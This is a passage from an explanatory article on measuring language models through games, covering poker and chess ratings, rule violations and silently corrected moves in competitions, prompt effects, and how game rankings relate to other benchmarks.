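| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.12. Random error can't explain this, since the poker results cover 900,000 hands and the chess ratings are hundreds of points apart. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. If a tester uses only one game, the choice of game therefore affects which model looks best, even if a program does all the scoring.

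GPT-5 mini was a weak opponent whose heavy losses raised the other nine models' average winnings. Poker winnings come from the other players, so the nine won an average of 94.9 units per 100 hands against it. A ninth of their hands were against GPT-5 mini, which added 10.5 units to their overall average. Without those hands, their average would be zero. Gemini 3 Flash's profit of 5.5 is therefore below the nine models' average.

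Grok 4 benefited in particular, finishing third in total winnings despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Win rates can also be inconsistent. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

Game Arena removes some sources of luck. Models play equal numbers of chess games with each colour, and each sequence of poker hands is dealt twice, with the players' cards swapped the second time. This works like showing a judge two answers in both orders. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no comparable remedy for the choice of opponents, and Game Arena's ratings will shift as models join and leave.

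A fixed opponent makes scores comparable over time. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested whether models could win Chinese chess endgames against a chess engine. The test is biased toward whatever works against that engine, but every model faces the same defence. Over 8,568 attempts, the 12 models found the correct first move more often than they went on to win. Checking only the first move against an answer key would have missed this weakness, which is a good argument for playing the game out.

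### Illegal moves and silent corrections

A model can also win because its opponents break the rules. *TextArena* (2025) provides more than 57 text games and an online leaderboard that groups human players as "Humanity". *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition there in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. The organisers checked what the rankings measured.

In Secret Mafia, another game of hidden roles, the top agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because an opponent had to forfeit. Games that ended early averaged fewer than three turns, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game. The agent was clearly good at following the rules, but many of its wins are weak evidence of skill at deception or deduction.

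Codenames, a game of one-word clues, had a milder version of the problem, with 38.6% of games ending in an illegal clue. The organisers suggest that testers read the ranking as a measure of surviving other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and failed games typically end before the halfway point. They found the allocation game Colonel Blotto much more reliable, with errors in 8.5% of games.

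A low error rate can be misleading, because the program may hide errors. The competition's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, recorded no errors, but it replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". A model that failed to answer therefore looked the same as one that chose to cooperate.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found the same fault in their own earlier work. They had limited replies to 1,024 tokens. Some models used up the limit on reasoning and returned nothing, so the program filled in fixed moves without warning. This invalidated all the published results for Kimi K2. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from cut-off replies.

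The prompt can also change how a model plays. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun changed how the prompt described a bluffing game, Claude Haiku's bluffing rate stayed near 59%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8% to at least 65%. A difference between two models under one prompt may therefore shrink or reverse under another.

Better software can prevent many rule violations. *AutoHarness* (2026) describes programs, written automatically for each game, that guide a model's moves. With them, models made only legal moves in games such as Battleship and Breakthrough. Results from such a set-up reflect strategy more and formatting less. In chess, by contrast, Game Arena gives models no list of legal moves and counts four failed attempts in one turn as a loss. Both are reasonable tests, but their scores are not comparable.

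### Does winning predict usefulness?

Human results show that a game is at least playable. In a user study that Schlangen and colleagues describe, people followed the format rules every time and averaged a quality score of 86.93 on four clembench games. They scored 72 at Wordle and 100 at picking out a described picture. The best model on the leaderboard at the time, o3-mini, averaged 82.23 on the same games. Low scores were therefore due to weaknesses in the models, not impossible tasks, although newer models have probably closed that gap.

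Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, asked what games measure that ordinary benchmarks miss. They tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were close on two large question sets but far apart on several clembench games. To check whether such differences matter, the researchers also gave the models tests of particular mental abilities. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both benchmark and game scores, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with game scores.

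This fits the idea that conversation needs abilities that answering single questions does not. But the study compared each of 11 abilities with two kinds of score across eight models, so about one of the 22 correlations should appear significant by chance. Momentè and colleagues call the link with social skills speculative, partly because the tests of those skills were designed for people.

Hakimov and colleagues compared the English game scores of five models with four other measures. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many of the ten model pairs each measure put in the same order as the game scores.

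| Compared with | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's human votes | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| BrowseComp, finding information on the web | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and a random order would match Arena's at least this well about 12% of the time. Still, the two rankings disagreed sharply on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had the third-best English game score among the nine models but stood 91st in Arena's ranking. It finished games reliably, but people did not much like its answers in open conversation. This shows that a tester cannot use game scores to predict what users will prefer. It doesn't prove that the games were wrong, because Arena's voters have biases of their own.

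Skill transfers between similar games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports that models' results on 50 computer-generated betting games predicted their strength on ten new games from the same generator, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The predictions were fixed before any of the new games began. The correlation was 0.83 for card games without betting. New games can therefore replace old ones that may have leaked into training data, without changing the ranking much. Game Arena's results for chess and poker suggest that this holds only within a family of related games.

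Agents trained to play provide the clearest evidence against treating wins as a measure of usefulness. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, the unrestricted division for three of the games allowed models of any size. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that its team had trained on those games won, finishing ahead of GPT-5 with ordinary prompts. Another team built a network of 6.8 million parameters that won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games. Nobody would choose either over GPT-5 as a general assistant. A game ranking can therefore be useful for comparing general-purpose models only if their developers have not trained them for its games, which outsiders usually cannot check.
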